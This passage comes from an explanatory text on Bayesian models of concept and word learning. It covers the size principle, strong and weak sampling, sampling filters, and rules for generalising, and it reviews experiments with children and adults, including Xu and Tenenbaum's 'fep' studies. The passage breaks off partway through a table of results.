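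The two parts of the score explain the result on the full data:

| Grammar | Number of rules | Log prior | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised list | 2,336 | −67,612 | −18,118 |
| One-state | 25 | −257 | −40,108 |
| Best regular | 169 | −2,083 | −25,696 |
| Best context-free | 120 | −1,567 | −26,111 |

The regular grammar fits the sentences better than the context-free one does, but it scores lower overall because it needs more rules. As the data grew, every grammar had to expand to cover new patterns, and the context-free grammar needed fewer additions because it could reuse its phrases. Among the best grammars of each kind, only the context-free ones produced the correct question about the smiling boy and not "Is the boy who smiling is happy?"

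Nobody can search all possible grammars, so a better regular grammar might exist. An automatic search starting from the hand-written grammars improved both the regular and the context-free grammars and widened the gap between them to 311. A separate search for regular grammars from scratch found none that beat the best context-free grammar on the larger datasets.

What to count as an example is a more serious worry. In the scores above, each pattern counts once, however often adults used it. When Perfors and colleagues counted every utterance separately, a grammar without nested phrases scored best. They resolved the conflict with a model in which a speaker either builds a new sentence from the grammar or repeats a stored one, and the context-free grammar again scored best. This model is reasonable, since people don't compose "How's it going?" afresh each time, but the case for the context-free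 grammar depends on it.

### Building blocks for number words

Riley and colleagues tested how much the outcome depends on the building blocks from which a learner makes hypotheses. They started from a model of how children learn number words, presented in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012). Children can usually recite "one, two, three, four" before they know what the words mean. They learn the meaning of "one", then "two", then "three", and at about three and a half they suddenly grasp all the rest.

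In the model, a hypothesis is a program that takes a set of objects and returns a number word. The learner builds it from basic operations, which include testing whether a set has exactly one, two or three members, removing an object from a set, and moving to the next word in the counting list. A program can also call itself. The prior favours short programs that reuse their parts, and the likelihood includes the size principle. The correct program is very short. It returns "one" if the set has one member; otherwise it removes an object, counts the rest and returns the next word.

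In *Cognitive Primitives and Bayesian Number Word Learning*, Riley, Savelson and Singh (2023) changed either the available tests or the frequencies of the words in the data. For each version, they ran a random search of 50,000 steps to find the correct program.

| Change to the model | Steps to reach the correct program | Children's stages? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,700 | Yes |
| Remove the test for three | 6,200 | No |
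| Remove the test for two | 35,100 | No |
| Remove the tests for two and three | 24,300 | No |
| Add a test for four | 33,100 | Yes, plus an extra stage at "four" |
| Remove the test for three, add one for four | 19,100 | No |
| Swap the frequencies of "two" and "three" | 17,000 | No |
| Swap the frequencies of "one" and "three" | 26,000 | No |
| Swap the frequencies of "one" and "two" | Not reached | – |
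| Swap the frequencies of "two" and "eight" | Not reached | – |
| Remove the test for one | Not reached | – |
| Remove the tests for one and two | Not reached | – |

The correct program was fairly robust, since seven of the eleven changes still led to it. The route that children take was much more fragile. Riley and colleagues suspect that the two failed runs with swapped frequencies would have succeeded with more steps. They take the failures more seriously in runs that lacked a test for one, because the counting program relies on that test to stop.

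The model also easily learned a system in which "two" means exactly two objects and "one" means any other number. Riley and colleagues know of no language that marks number this way. Building blocks rich enough to express counting can also express many systems that people don't use, so the model needs further restrictions to account for human learning.

### When the true hypothesis is not on the list

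Restricting the list of hypotheses makes learning possible but may leave out the true rule. Suppose the rule is "multiples of 20", and the player considers only "multiples of 10", "even numbers" and "all numbers", with equal priors. The program prints 40, 100, 20 and 80. The posterior of "multiples of 10" is now 0.998, and after four more examples it is 0.999997. The player is almost certain of a rule that wrongly includes 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and no later example will contradict it.

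The same thing happens whenever the list contains a hypothesis broader than the truth. Examples eventually rule out every hypothesis that leaves out part of the true extension. Among those that cover all of it, the size principle favours the smallest, by odds that grow with each example, so the learner becomes ever more confident in that hypothesis. If some cases are more common than others, the learner settles on the covering hypothesis that gives the examples the highest average log probability, which need not be the smallest.

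The posterior can't reveal the mistake, because it only compares the candidates with one another. The player has to check whether the most probable candidate predicts the data well. After 20 numbers drawn at random from the ten multiples of 10, about one multiple should still be missing. Here at least five would be missing, which is a reason to look for a narrower rule.

A player who then thinks of "multiples of 20" can score it on all the examples so far. Even with prior odds of 1 to 99, it overtakes "multiples of 10" after seven examples. But those odds must reflect how plausible the rule was before the game began. A player can find some rule that closely fits almost any run of numbers, and giving each such rule a high prior amounts to considering every subset again.

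If no hypothesis on the list covers the true concept, the examples eventually rule out every candidate and the learner knows that something is wrong. Adding a catch-all such as "all numbers" removes this warning, because the catch-all survives every example even when it is far too broad.

### Using a language model to propose hypotheses

A language model can suggest hypotheses that a modeller would not have thought of. In the system of Piriyakulkij and colleagues, GPT-4 takes the examples and proposes rules in English, each with Python code that checks whether a case obeys it. The system keeps a limited pool of rules, reweights them by Bayes' rule as examples arrive, and prompts GPT-4 to revise them. On 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers, it was better than an earlier program at predicting which ones people would find hard, though it was limited to five proposals and the earlier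 program to 500,000.

A small pool of hypotheses also reproduces a human error, which is to let the order of the examples affect the conclusion. People who see 30, 31 and 33 first tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and keep to it even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end, they settle on multiples of three and disregard the 31. A learner who scored every hypothesis would reach the same posterior in either order, because the product of the likelihoods doesn't depend on their order. The system showed the same order effect as people, and reducing its pool from 70 rules to 20 imitated people who were distracted by a memory task.

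The likelihood that Piriyakulkij and colleagues specify for number categories has no size term, so an example supports every rule that includes it equally, whether the rule covers five numbers or fifty. With only positive examples, their system would therefore never favour a longer, narrower description over "all numbers". Any protection it has against overgeneralising presumably comes from GPT-4 proposing sensible rules. A size term would be simple to add, since one can run each rule's code on all hundred numbers and count the members.

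The authors also acknowledge that the system can't learn concepts that the language model doesn't already understand. A true hypothesis can therefore still be missing, and the omission is harder to notice when no person wrote the list of hypotheses. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Image Recognition in Vision-Language Models through Human-like Concept Guidance* (2025) describes a related use, in which a language model repeatedly samples concepts that help distinguish given classes of image. This approximates the prior that people might bring to the task, but it needs several classes to contrast, which a learner with examples of only one category doesn't have.

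Other researchers put the prior into the network. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trained a network only on artificial sequences sampled from a constructed prior over possible "languages". The trained network could then pick up the patterns of real text given to it as input. This gives some support to the idea that a general prior over languages is enough to start from, though predicting text is easier than recognising that an unheard sentence is ungrammatical.

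*An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) offers evidence that ordinary language models strengthen the features that the examples share rather than work through a list of candidate concepts. They can do this with positive examples alone. If they don't use a list, their prior lies in what they learned during training, and nobody can check it for missing hypotheses as they could a written list.

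### Does the prior do all the work?

A sceptic would be partly right to suspect that the modeller puts the answer in by hand when choosing which hypotheses to list. Leaving a hypothesis out gives it a prior of zero, which no amount of data can change, whereas enough data can overturn any prior above zero. Xu and Tenenbaum's tree leaves out nearly all possible hypotheses.

But the prior cannot explain why people change their minds when new examples rule out no hypotheses. After one Dalmatian, adults extended the new word to other dogs 76% of the time. After three Dalmatians, they did so 16% of the time. The prior and the set of hypotheses that fitted the examples were the same in both cases. When Xu and Tenenbaum removed the size principle from their model and kept the prior, the model no longer narrowed the word's meaning after the extra examples.

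The number game gives the sceptic more support. Removing the size principle slightly improved the fit of Bazigaran and Sohn's model to people's answers, and giving rules 90% of the prior improved it more.

Perfors (2008), in *Learnability, representation, and language*, argues that every learning system has something built in. In a neural network, this is harder to see because it lies in the architecture, starting weights, learning rule and training procedure. She argues that it is more useful to ask what knowledge a model assumes than how much, and that the assumptions in a Bayesian model are at least explicit.

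Perfors also warns that heavy preparation of the data can make it hard to tell whether the model or the modeller has done the learning. The grammar comparison is open to this criticism. Its learner received the part of speech of every word, and the researchers had removed some sentences from its data. It also chose among grammars that people trained in linguistics had written or that a search had derived for it. The comparison shows that the sentences Adam heard contain enough evidence to favour nested phrases once those grammars are among the hypotheses, but a child would still have to come up with the grammars.

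## Establishing how the examples were chosen

A learner with a sensible prior can still go wrong by misjudging how the examples were chosen. The size principle assumes strong sampling, in which whoever supplies the examples draws them from the true extension. Under weak sampling, somebody picks cases without regard to that extension and then finds out whether each one belongs to it.

In the number game so far, the program has printed numbers that fit its rule. Suppose the player types in numbers instead, and the program answers "yes" or "no". The player tries 60, 80, 10 and 30 and gets four yeses. These are the same positive examples as before, but the player would have typed them whatever the rule was. The probability of a yes to 60 is 1 whether the rule is "multiples of 10" or "even numbers".

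If somebody draws at random from all N possible cases, the probability of drawing 60 and learning that it belongs is 1/N under every hypothesis that includes 60. The posterior odds between those hypotheses therefore equal the prior odds.

If the prior odds are 1 to 99 against "multiples of 10", they are still 1 to 99 after four positive examples or four hundred, so the examples no longer help with the subset problem.

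Weak sampling makes up for this by allowing negative examples. A player who types 34 and gets a "no" has refuted "even numbers". If the rule is "multiples of 10" and the player types numbers at random, each has a 40% chance of being an even number that breaks the rule, so ten tries will almost certainly include one. This doesn't work if the player tries only numbers that fit a hunch. A player who suspects "multiples of 10" and types only those will get a "yes" every time, which is no evidence against "even numbers".

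Discarding the negative examples turns weak sampling into strong sampling. Muggleton's teacher does this by keeping only the cases that belong to the category. The learner therefore needs to know whether belonging to the category affected a case's chance of being seen.

### When only some examples come from the category

Learners are often unsure which kind of sampling they face, or face a mixture. Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012), in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, combine the two in one formula. Let t be the probability that any given example is strongly sampled, and N the number of possible cases. Then:

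P(x | h) = (1 − t)/N + t/(size of h) if h includes x, and 0 otherwise

With t = 1 this is strong sampling, and with t = 0 it is weak sampling. The table shows the results for the two number rules, with N = 100. The last column shows how many multiples of 10 it takes for the smaller rule to become more probable than the larger one, starting from prior odds of 1 to 99.

| t | Likelihood under "multiples of 10" | Likelihood under "even numbers" | Factor per example | Examples needed |
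|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.015 | 3.67 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.011 | 1.73 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0109 | 0.0101 | 1.08 | 61 |
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1 | Never |

Moderate doubt about how the examples were sampled only slightly increases the number needed here. Even when t, the weight given to strong sampling, is 0.0001, the learner needs only about 5,700 examples. Navarro and colleagues point out that every learner with t above zero eventually reaches the same conclusion. A child who gives strong sampling very little weight might still learn a restriction from years of hearing speech.

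They suggest thinking of t as the share of examples that carry new information, so that n examples are worth t × n. This is only a rough guide. When t is 0.1, it would put the threshold at 29 examples, but the formula gives 9. If the rule is "multiples of 10", the number 60 is drawn by strong sampling with probability 0.1 × 1/10, or 0.010, and by weak sampling with probability 0.9 × 1/100, or 0.009. More than half of the positive examples are therefore strongly sampled, even though only a tenth of all picks are.

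The result also depends on N. With 10,000 possible numbers instead of 100, a weakly sampled pick would hardly ever obey the rule, so three examples would be enough even at t = 0.1. Someone playing a number game knows N, but a child learning a word can only guess how many things the word might have applied to.

### Repeated and related examples

Navarro and colleagues imagine somebody learning how strong beer is. The first two beers are both Victoria Bitter, at 4.6% alcohol. The third is Tooheys New, also 4.6%, and the fourth is Coopers Pale Ale, at 4.5%. If these were four independent draws from all the world's beers, they would be good evidence that beer is always between 4% and 5%. But the second Victoria Bitter adds nothing to the first, and all three brands are Australian and sold in similar bars, so the learner shouldn't be very surprised by Duvel, a Belgian beer at 8.5%.

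When examples come in groups like this, the exponent in the size principle should be the number of independent picks, not the number of examples. Suppose a program prints twelve multiples of 10 in three batches of four. It picks the first number in each batch at random, then fills the batch with numbers that have the same last digit. The twelve numbers include only three independent picks, so they multiply the odds of "multiples of 10" over "even numbers" by 5^3, or 125. A player who treats them as twelve separate picks will multiply the odds by 5^12, or about 244 million.

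Real examples are rarely grouped so neatly, and the learner may have to estimate how many independent picks they count as. Underestimating is safer because it delays the right conclusion by some examples, whereas overestimating can make the learner almost certain of a category that is too narrow.

### Filters that hide some cases

In the 17th century, European naturalists had seen many swans, all of them white. Seeing more swans in Europe would not have taught them that some swans are black, because the black ones were in Australia. Location acted as a filter, so the naturalists could see only some members of the category.

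Hayes, Banner and Navarro (2017), in *Sampling frames, Bayesian inference and inductive reasoning*, give the example of someone trying to find out which plants make them sneeze. If they test only sunflowers, and most of these cause sneezing, the lack of daisies is no evidence about whether daisies do too. If they instead look at plants that have all tested positive for the allergy, and most are sunflowers, the lack of daisies suggests that daisies are harmless. The first procedure is category sampling, which selects cases by their kind, and the second is property sampling, which selects cases because they have the property in question. The size principle applies only under property sampling.

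A learner who knows about a filter can correct for it by counting only the members that could have got through. Suppose a faulty screen can display only numbers ending in 0. Only 10 of the 50 members of "even numbers" can appear, so each has a probability of 1/10, the same as under "multiples of 10", and the examples don't change the odds. If the screen instead hides half of the 40 even numbers that aren't multiples of 10, "even numbers" has 30 visible members and each example multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 5. If it hides everything above 50, each example still multiplies the odds by 5, because the number of visible members halves under both rules.

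An unknown filter is worse. Suppose that the player gives a 10% probability to the screen having this fault, whatever the rule is. "Even numbers" then has two ways of producing a run of n multiples of 10. The screen may be working, in which case the run has probability (1/50)^n, or it may be faulty, in which case it has probability (1/10)^n. The likelihood ratio in favour of "multiples of 10" is:

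1 ÷ (0.9/5^n + 0.1)

This ratio is 9.3 after three examples and can never exceed 10. From prior odds of 1 to 99, the smaller rule can therefore reach odds of at most 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. In general, if f is the prior probability of a filter that hides exactly the disputed cases, the examples can multiply the odds by at most 1/f. Near that limit, more data from the same source barely help, and the player has to inspect the screen.

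People take account of how examples were filtered when they generalise from them. In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) showed 100 students twenty small birds from an unexplored island, all with an invented property called "plaxium blood". Half of the students learned that the expedition had time to sample only small birds, and the other half that it had kept only animals that passed a screening test for plaxium. Both groups saw the same birds, but the students who knew about the screening test were less willing to extend the property to other animals.

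Some students in each group then saw five other animals without plaxium. This sharply reduced generalisation among those who thought the expedition had sampled only small birds. There was little evidence of any change among those who knew about the screening test, as expected if they had already drawn the same conclusion from the absence of other animals.

A second experiment, with 225 people, tested the effect of the number of examples. A robot was collecting rocks on another planet, and every rock it found with plaxium was small. Some people learned that its claw could hold only small rocks, and others learned that it had used a camera that detects plaxium. The groups did not clearly differ after two rocks. After six, those who knew about the camera were less willing than the others to believe that large rocks contained plaxium, and the difference was larger after twelve.

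Hayes and colleagues had less success predicting the effect of rarity. If large rocks are rare, their absence is weak evidence even when the camera could have found them, so the difference between claw and camera should shrink. The difference did not clearly shrink in an experiment with 789 people, or in three similar experiments. Taking a further experiment into account, the researchers concluded that rarity matters, but people seem to find it harder to allow for than the filter.

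### How well people allow for sampling

Infants may already use information about how somebody chose the examples. In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) showed infants of about 15 months a box with a transparent front. It held either 12 blue balls and 4 yellow ones, or 4 blue and 12 yellow. An experimenter took out one or more blue balls, squeezed them to make them squeak, and then handed the infant a yellow ball that did not squeak. An infant who expected yellow balls to squeak would presumably squeeze it.

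Three blue balls from a mostly yellow box are a suspicious coincidence unless the experimenter is choosing balls that squeak and only the blue ones do. If b is the share of blue balls, n the number taken out, and a the prior probability that the experimenter is choosing from the squeaky balls and not from the whole box, the likelihood ratio in favour of "only blue balls squeak" over "all balls squeak" is:

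a/b^n + (1 − a)

The table uses a = 0.5 except in the last two rows, where the experimenter's behaviour gave the answer away.

| Box | What the experimenter did | Likelihood ratio for "only blue balls squeak" | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly blue | Took out three blue balls | 1.7 | 80% |
| Mostly yellow | Took out one blue ball | 2.5 | 82% |
| Mostly yellow | Took out one and squeezed it six times | 2.5 | 82% |
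| Mostly yellow | Took out two blue balls | 8.5 | 47% |
| Mostly yellow | Took out three blue balls | 32.5 | 33%, and 38% in a repeat |
| Mostly yellow | Shook the box until three blue balls fell out | 1 | 76% |
| Mostly blue | Searched visibly for three blue balls | 2.4 | 73% |

In the most telling case, the shaken box, infants saw the same three blue balls come from the same mostly yellow box, but the experimenter had evidently not selected them, and twice as many infants tried the yellow ball. Each group had only about 15 to 17 infants, so the individual percentages are rough. The results also can't show whether infants work out the sampling process from the balls or simply expect people to choose on purpose. Both accounts fit the results well, but the assumption that people pick at random does not fit at all.

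The formula covers only two ways of choosing the examples. If an experimenter picked only blue balls because they liked blue or could reach no others, the balls would be blue whichever hypothesis was true, so no number of them could settle the question.

In a separate study of 24 children and 14 adults, Xu and Tenenbaum compared examples chosen by a teacher with examples chosen by the learner. In both conditions, participants ended up with three objects of the same narrow kind, all labelled with a new word. In one condition, a teacher who knew the word picked all three objects. In the other, the teacher labelled one object and the learner correctly guessed two more. Both children and adults restricted the word to the narrow kind more often when the teacher had picked all three objects.

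The difference for adults was very large, at 1.49 standard deviations, but the estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 2.97. *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (Lewis and Frank, 2016) repeated the study five times with 1,185 adults in all. The difference went in the same direction every time and was statistically significant in the last two experiments, which included the largest. Pooling these results with the original ones gave a difference of 0.53 standard deviations, about a third of the first estimate for adults, which suggests that the effect is real but moderate.

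It may not be purely an effect of strong sampling either. Hayes, Banner and Navarro complain that studies of this kind tend to confuse strong sampling with helpful sampling. A helpful teacher would teach a word for dogs by deliberately showing different breeds rather than drawing examples at random, so three Dalmatians from such a teacher count against "dogs" more heavily than the size principle alone implies.

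People can draw opposite conclusions about grammar from the same sentences. In *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, Hsu and Griffiths (2016) taught 22 adults a miniature language with four verbs and three word orders. One verb appeared 18 times in one order and never in a second order that two of the other verbs allowed. Half the participants heard the correct sentences from an adult character who always spoke properly and the incorrect ones from a child who never did. The other half saw the same sentences, guessed whether each was grammatical and were then told the answer.

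Most people who had listened to speakers judged the missing combination ungrammatical, while most who had guessed and received answers judged it grammatical. But when the second group had to describe scenes themselves, they put the verb in the missing order only 20% of the time. They seem to have noticed that the verb never occurred in that order, without taking this as evidence that the order was forbidden.

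The listeners may have been stricter about everything, since they accepted a verb only about 70% of the time in the two orders it allowed, while the other group always accepted it. But they rejected the missing combination more than this general strictness would explain. Hsu and Griffiths found the same pattern with 50 people after adding another flexible verb and telling everyone that such verbs existed, and again with 80 people and a rule about contractions. A more serious problem is that the listeners also heard ungrammatical sentences, which a learner with positive-only data would not. In a version without them, the difference went the same way but was only marginally significant. These experiments also don't show whether children learning grammar make the same distinction.

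When people aren't told how examples were chosen, their assumptions vary widely. Navarro and colleagues showed 22 students temperatures at which a bacterium survives and asked how likely it was to survive at other temperatures. The students also answered two similar problems. In each problem, they then saw more examples, which often fell within the range already seen. A single set of answers can't distinguish a prior for narrow ranges from a belief in strong sampling, since both make people generalise cautiously. But only strong sampling predicts that people become more cautious as further examples fall inside the same range.

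The probability people gave to values beyond an unchanged edge of the range fell by only 2.3 percentage points on average with each new set of examples. In a second experiment, with 20 people, the fall was equivalent to 3.0 points. Individuals differed greatly. Some behaved as if t were 1, some as if it were 0, and many fell in between, usually closer to 0.

The second experiment also varied the story. Some people read that a local guide had given them delicious fruit, and others that they had gathered it more or less at random. This made no detectable difference, perhaps because the hint was too subtle. Vong, Hendrickson and colleagues (2013) recruited 318 people for *The role of sampling assumptions in generalization with multiple categories* and used a plainer contrast. The temperatures came either from scientists who had identified where the bacteria were alive or from an automatic process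 that tested various temperatures. This time, people generalised less in the version that implied strong sampling. A few extra examples still had little reliable effect, but people were clearly more cautious in a follow-up with many more.

People don't always follow the size principle, even when given explicit instructions. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, asked 41 students which of two arguments better supported the claim that raccoons have some biological property. One argument cited only lions, and the other cited lions, tigers and house cats. Under strong sampling, three kinds of cat suggest that the property is confined to cats, so the argument citing only lions should be stronger.

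Some students read that the facts came from opening a book at random in its section on animals with the property. They preferred the single example 30% of the time, compared with about 14% among students who read that somebody had chosen animals and then checked them (weak sampling). The instructions moved people in the right direction, but even the first group preferred the three cats more often, at 43%. Students who read nothing about the source preferred the three cats 66% of the time, much like the weak sampling group. Many people apparently treat more examples as better evidence without considering what the additional examples have in common.

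### Questions to ask before trusting an absence

Since intuition is so variable, it is worth asking these questions explicitly about any set of positive examples:

1. **Could a case outside the category have appeared?** If somebody chose the cases first and checked them afterwards, look for the ones that failed. If the source discarded the failures, the rest may count as strongly sampled. If nobody tried the disputed cases, leave the odds at the prior.
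2. **Could a disputed case have got through if it belonged?** It may be too large for the claw, live on another continent or appear only at night. Compare the hypotheses using only the members that the source could have shown.
3. **How often should disputed cases have appeared?** A short run without rare cases means little.
4. **How many independent picks are there?** Count repeats, copies and examples from a single occasion as fewer picks, and lean towards the lower figure.
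5. **How probable is a filter nobody has noticed?** If it is 5%, no quantity of examples can multiply the odds by more than 20. One check is to look for cases known to belong that the same filter would hide. If those are missing too, the absence of the disputed cases says more about the source than about the category.
6. **Can anyone test a disputed case directly?** A single reliable "no" rules out the broader hypothesis.

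## Deciding how far to generalise to new cases

After working out the posterior, a learner still needs a rule for using it to decide about new cases. For example, someone who has seen three feps, all Dalmatians, must decide whether to call a poodle a fep.

The smallest-fit rule accepts a new case only if it belongs to the smallest hypothesis that includes every example. This is the subset principle applied to a single decision. The most-probable rule picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior and accepts whatever that hypothesis includes. Hypothesis averaging doesn't pick a hypothesis at all. It adds up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that include the new case, and the total is the probability that the case belongs:

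P(y belongs | X) = sum of P(h | X) over every hypothesis h that includes y

The rules can give different answers even in the number game. Suppose again that "even numbers" starts with odds of 99 to 1 over "multiples of 10", and that the program prints only multiples of 10. The player has to judge whether 34 fits the program's rule.

| Multiples of 10 seen | Smallest fit | Most probable | Averaging |
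|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | 0.95 |
| 2 | No | Yes | 0.80 |
| 3 | No | No | 0.44 |
| 4 | No | No | 0.14 |

The smallest-fit rule ignores the prior, so it rejects 34 from the start, when the player still has good reason to expect "even numbers". The most-probable rule switches from yes to no at the third example without showing that the answer was close. Averaging gives a probability that reflects how unsure the player is.

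If the player has to answer yes or no, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy is to say yes whenever the averaged probability is above 1/2. This gives the same answers as the most-probable rule when there are only two hypotheses, but may not when there are three or more. Suppose the posterior is 0.4 for "Dalmatians", 0.35 for "dogs" and 0.25 for "animals". The most probable meaning excludes poodles, but a poodle has a 0.6 probability of being a fep because the other two meanings include it.

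Averaging also lets the learner account for some mistakes being worse than others. If the loss is A for wrongly accepting a case and R for wrongly rejecting one, the learner should accept when the probability is above A ÷ (A + R). When wrong acceptance is ten times as bad, the cutoff is 10/11, or about 0.91, so the learner should not treat the poodle as a fep.

### How far to go beyond the outermost examples

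Many categories are ranges, and a learner has to judge how far they extend past the examples. Suppose three batches of a medicine stayed usable when stored at 4, 7 and 10 degrees, and these temperatures are a random sample from the range in which the medicine keeps. Somebody now wants to store a batch at 12 degrees.

Let r be the distance between the lowest and highest examples, here 6 degrees, and let d be the distance from the new point to the nearest example, here 2 degrees. Any range that fits extends a distance x below the lowest example and a distance z above the highest, where either can be zero. Its width is s = r + x + z.

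Tenenbaum uses a scale-free prior for learners who have no idea how wide the range might be. It gives a range of width s a prior density proportional to 1/s, wherever the range lies. A width between 1 and 2 degrees is then as probable as one between 10 and 20. The probability that the new point belongs follows in four steps:

1. Multiply the prior, 1/s, by the likelihood of n examples, 1/s^n. Each range that fits gets a weight of 1/(r + x + z)^(n+1).
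2. Add up (that is, integrate) these weights over every x from zero upwards. The result is 1 ÷ [n(r + z)^n].
3. Add this up over every z from d upwards, because only those ranges reach the new point. The result is 1 ÷ [n(n − 1)(r + d)^(n−1)].
4. Setting d to zero in step 3 gives the total for all the ranges that fit. Divide the first total by the second.

Everything cancels except:

P(the new point belongs) = 1 ÷ (1 + d/r)^(n−1)

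The probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 2/6)^2, or 0.56, for 12 degrees and 0.25 for 16 degrees. If seven more batches keep at temperatures between 4 and 10 degrees, the probability for 12 degrees falls to 0.08, even though those batches are also consistent with a wider range.

The learner can find the point where the odds are even by setting the formula to 1/2, which gives d = r × (2^(1/(n−1)) − 1). The boundary moves in quickly as examples accumulate:

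| Examples | Even-odds boundary beyond the outermost example | Share of the true range that the smallest-fit rule misses, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00r | 67% |
| 3 | 0.41r | 50% |
| 4 | 0.26r | 40% |
| 6 | 0.15r | 29% |
| 10 | 0.08r | 18% |
| 50 | 0.01r | 4% |

With three batches, the boundary lies about 2.5 degrees beyond each end, at 1.5 and 12.5 degrees. If wrongly accepting a temperature is ten times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the learner should accept temperatures only up to 0.3 degrees beyond the examples.

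A reader who distrusts the prior can check the formula without it. Two random points cut a range into three pieces, one below both points, one between them and one above. No piece tends to be longer than the others, so the top piece is longer than the middle one half the time. This matches the even-odds boundary of 1.00r for two examples. The same reasoning with n points and n + 1 pieces gives the whole formula as a long-run frequency, whatever the true range is.

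It also explains the last column. The smallest-fit rule always leaves out the two end pieces, which together make up 2/(n + 1) of the range on average. The rule never accepts a temperature it shouldn't, but with three examples it typically misses half of those it should accept. The most-probable rule does no better here, because the weight in step 1 is greatest for the narrowest range, which also stops at the outermost examples.

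The formula needs at least two different examples. A single example has no spread, so it doesn't indicate the scale, and the learner needs a prior assumption about how wide such ranges usually are.

### Guessing rectangles from dots

Tenenbaum tested whether people generalise in this way by asking them to guess rectangles. In the cover story, healthy levels of insulin and cholesterol each lay between a minimum and a maximum, so together they formed a rectangle on a graph. Tenenbaum showed participants dots on a screen, told them that the dots were random examples from the rectangle, and asked them to mark out their guess with a mouse.

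Six people each completed 216 trials, one for every combination of six horizontal spreads, six vertical spreads and six numbers of dots. The spreads ranged from 0.25 to 8 units in a window 24 units wide, and the number of dots ranged from 2 to 50.

People's rectangles extended further past the dots when the dots were more spread out, and less far when there were more dots. The spread also mattered less when there were many dots. The smallest-fit rule predicts none of these effects, because under that rule the rectangle always fits tightly around the dots.

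A learner who assumes weak sampling has the opposite problem, because only the prior determines how far to generalise. If the expected width is σ, a new case 0.69σ beyond the outermost dot is as likely to belong to the category as not, regardless of how many dots there are or how far apart they are.

Averaging with the size principle predicts both effects. The scale-free prior gave the right general pattern, but it makes the extra distance strictly proportional to the spread, whereas people's guesses levelled off when there were few dots. For two dots 8 units apart, for example, the formula puts the boundary another 8 units beyond each dot, which would fill the entire window. Tenenbaum got an excellent fit using an expected-size prior with an expected width of 5 units.

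Tenenbaum tested only six people and reported their average, which may hide differences between them. The participants also knew that the dots were random examples from the rectangle. When Navarro and colleagues did not specify whether examples were chosen this way in their study of bacteria and temperatures, additional examples had much less effect.

### One Dalmatian, three Dalmatians, three dogs

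The same three rules apply to categories such as dogs and animals, even though a learner can't measure their edges. Xu and Tenenbaum tested the rules with 22 adults, who helped Mr. Frog, a puppet who spoke another language, pick out objects. On each trial, the adults saw one or three photographs with a label such as "fep" and chose the other feps from 24 test objects: eight animals, eight vegetables and eight vehicles.

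The animals included two more Dalmatians, two dogs of other breeds and four animals that weren't dogs. The vegetables and vehicles had the same structure, with green peppers as a subset of peppers and yellow trucks as a subset of trucks. Psychologists call the middle level, which contains most everyday names such as "dog", the basic level. The table uses the dogs as an example, but the percentages are averages over all three groups.

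| Examples shown | Chose other Dalmatians | Chose other breeds of dog | Chose other animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Three Dalmatians | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Three different dogs | – | 91% | 4% |
| Three different animals | 94% | 91% | 87% |

After one example, people generalised widely but with some hesitation. After three, they accepted nearly everything in the narrowest natural category that covered the examples and almost nothing outside it. They hardly ever chose a vegetable or vehicle as a fep when the example was an animal.

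The smallest-fit rule predicts the answers well after three examples but fails after one, when it would reject every dog that isn't a Dalmatian. The most-probable rule can explain why people accept other dogs after one Dalmatian, if the prior favours basic-level categories. But it then gives the same answer after three different dogs (a Dalmatian, a terrier and a mutt), since "dogs" is the most probable meaning both times. People accepted other breeds 76% of the time after one Dalmatian and 91% after the three different dogs. Averaging predicts this increase because the terrier and the mutt rule out "Dalmatians", whose probability moves to the broader meanings.

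These percentages show that the group's answers follow the whole posterior, not only its highest point. They are weaker evidence that each person averages over possible meanings, because the group would produce the same figure if each person settled on one meaning and 76% of them settled on "dogs" or something broader.

Xu and Tenenbaum ran two similar experiments with three- and four-year-olds, using toys instead of photographs. In the first, 36 children chose freely from all 24 toys. Their choices were noisy, perhaps because 24 toys were too many, and some children especially liked the Dalmatians, which were film merchandise. In the second, another 36 children answered yes-or-no questions about ten toys, and terriers replaced the Dalmatians.

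| Examples shown | Free choice: other breeds | Free choice: other animals | Yes or no: other breeds | Yes or no: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 31% | 3% | 40% | 17% |
| Three dogs of the same breed | 13% | 3% | 6% | 0% |
| Three different dogs | 47% | 15% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 53% | 43% | 88% | 62% |

Children were much less willing than adults to extend a word from one dog to other breeds, but they also narrowed its meaning after three similar examples.

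The second experiment also tested a simpler explanation, that children narrow a word's meaning because they hear the word more often. When there was only one toy, the experimenter labelled it three times, putting it down and picking it up again in between, so both groups heard the word three times. Children who saw one terrier labelled three times accepted other breeds 40% of the time, compared with 6% for those who saw three terriers labelled once each. Children seem to count separate examples rather than repetitions of the word, as the size principle requires.

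### Showing the examples one at a time

In these experiments, learners could compare the three Dalmatians side by side. John Spencer and colleagues argued in 2011 that this comparison might cause the narrowing by drawing attention to details that the objects share, such as spots. But children usually meet the examples of a word at different times. When Spencer's group showed adults one picture at a time, for one second each time, the effect reversed, and people accepted slightly more dogs of other breeds after three Dalmatians than after one.

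Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, noticed that the two sets of experiments also differed in other ways. Xu and Tenenbaum's adults saw all the single-example trials first, whereas Spencer's group began with three-example trials in its main experiments. Lewis and Frank ran 12 experiments with 50 people each, varying the timing, the order and grouping of the trials, and whether the single-example and three-example trials used the same word.

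The table gives the narrowing effect in each experiment, in standard deviations. A positive number means that people accepted fewer basic-level matches after three narrow examples than after one.

| Order of trials | Examples shown together | Examples shown one at a time |
|---|---|---|
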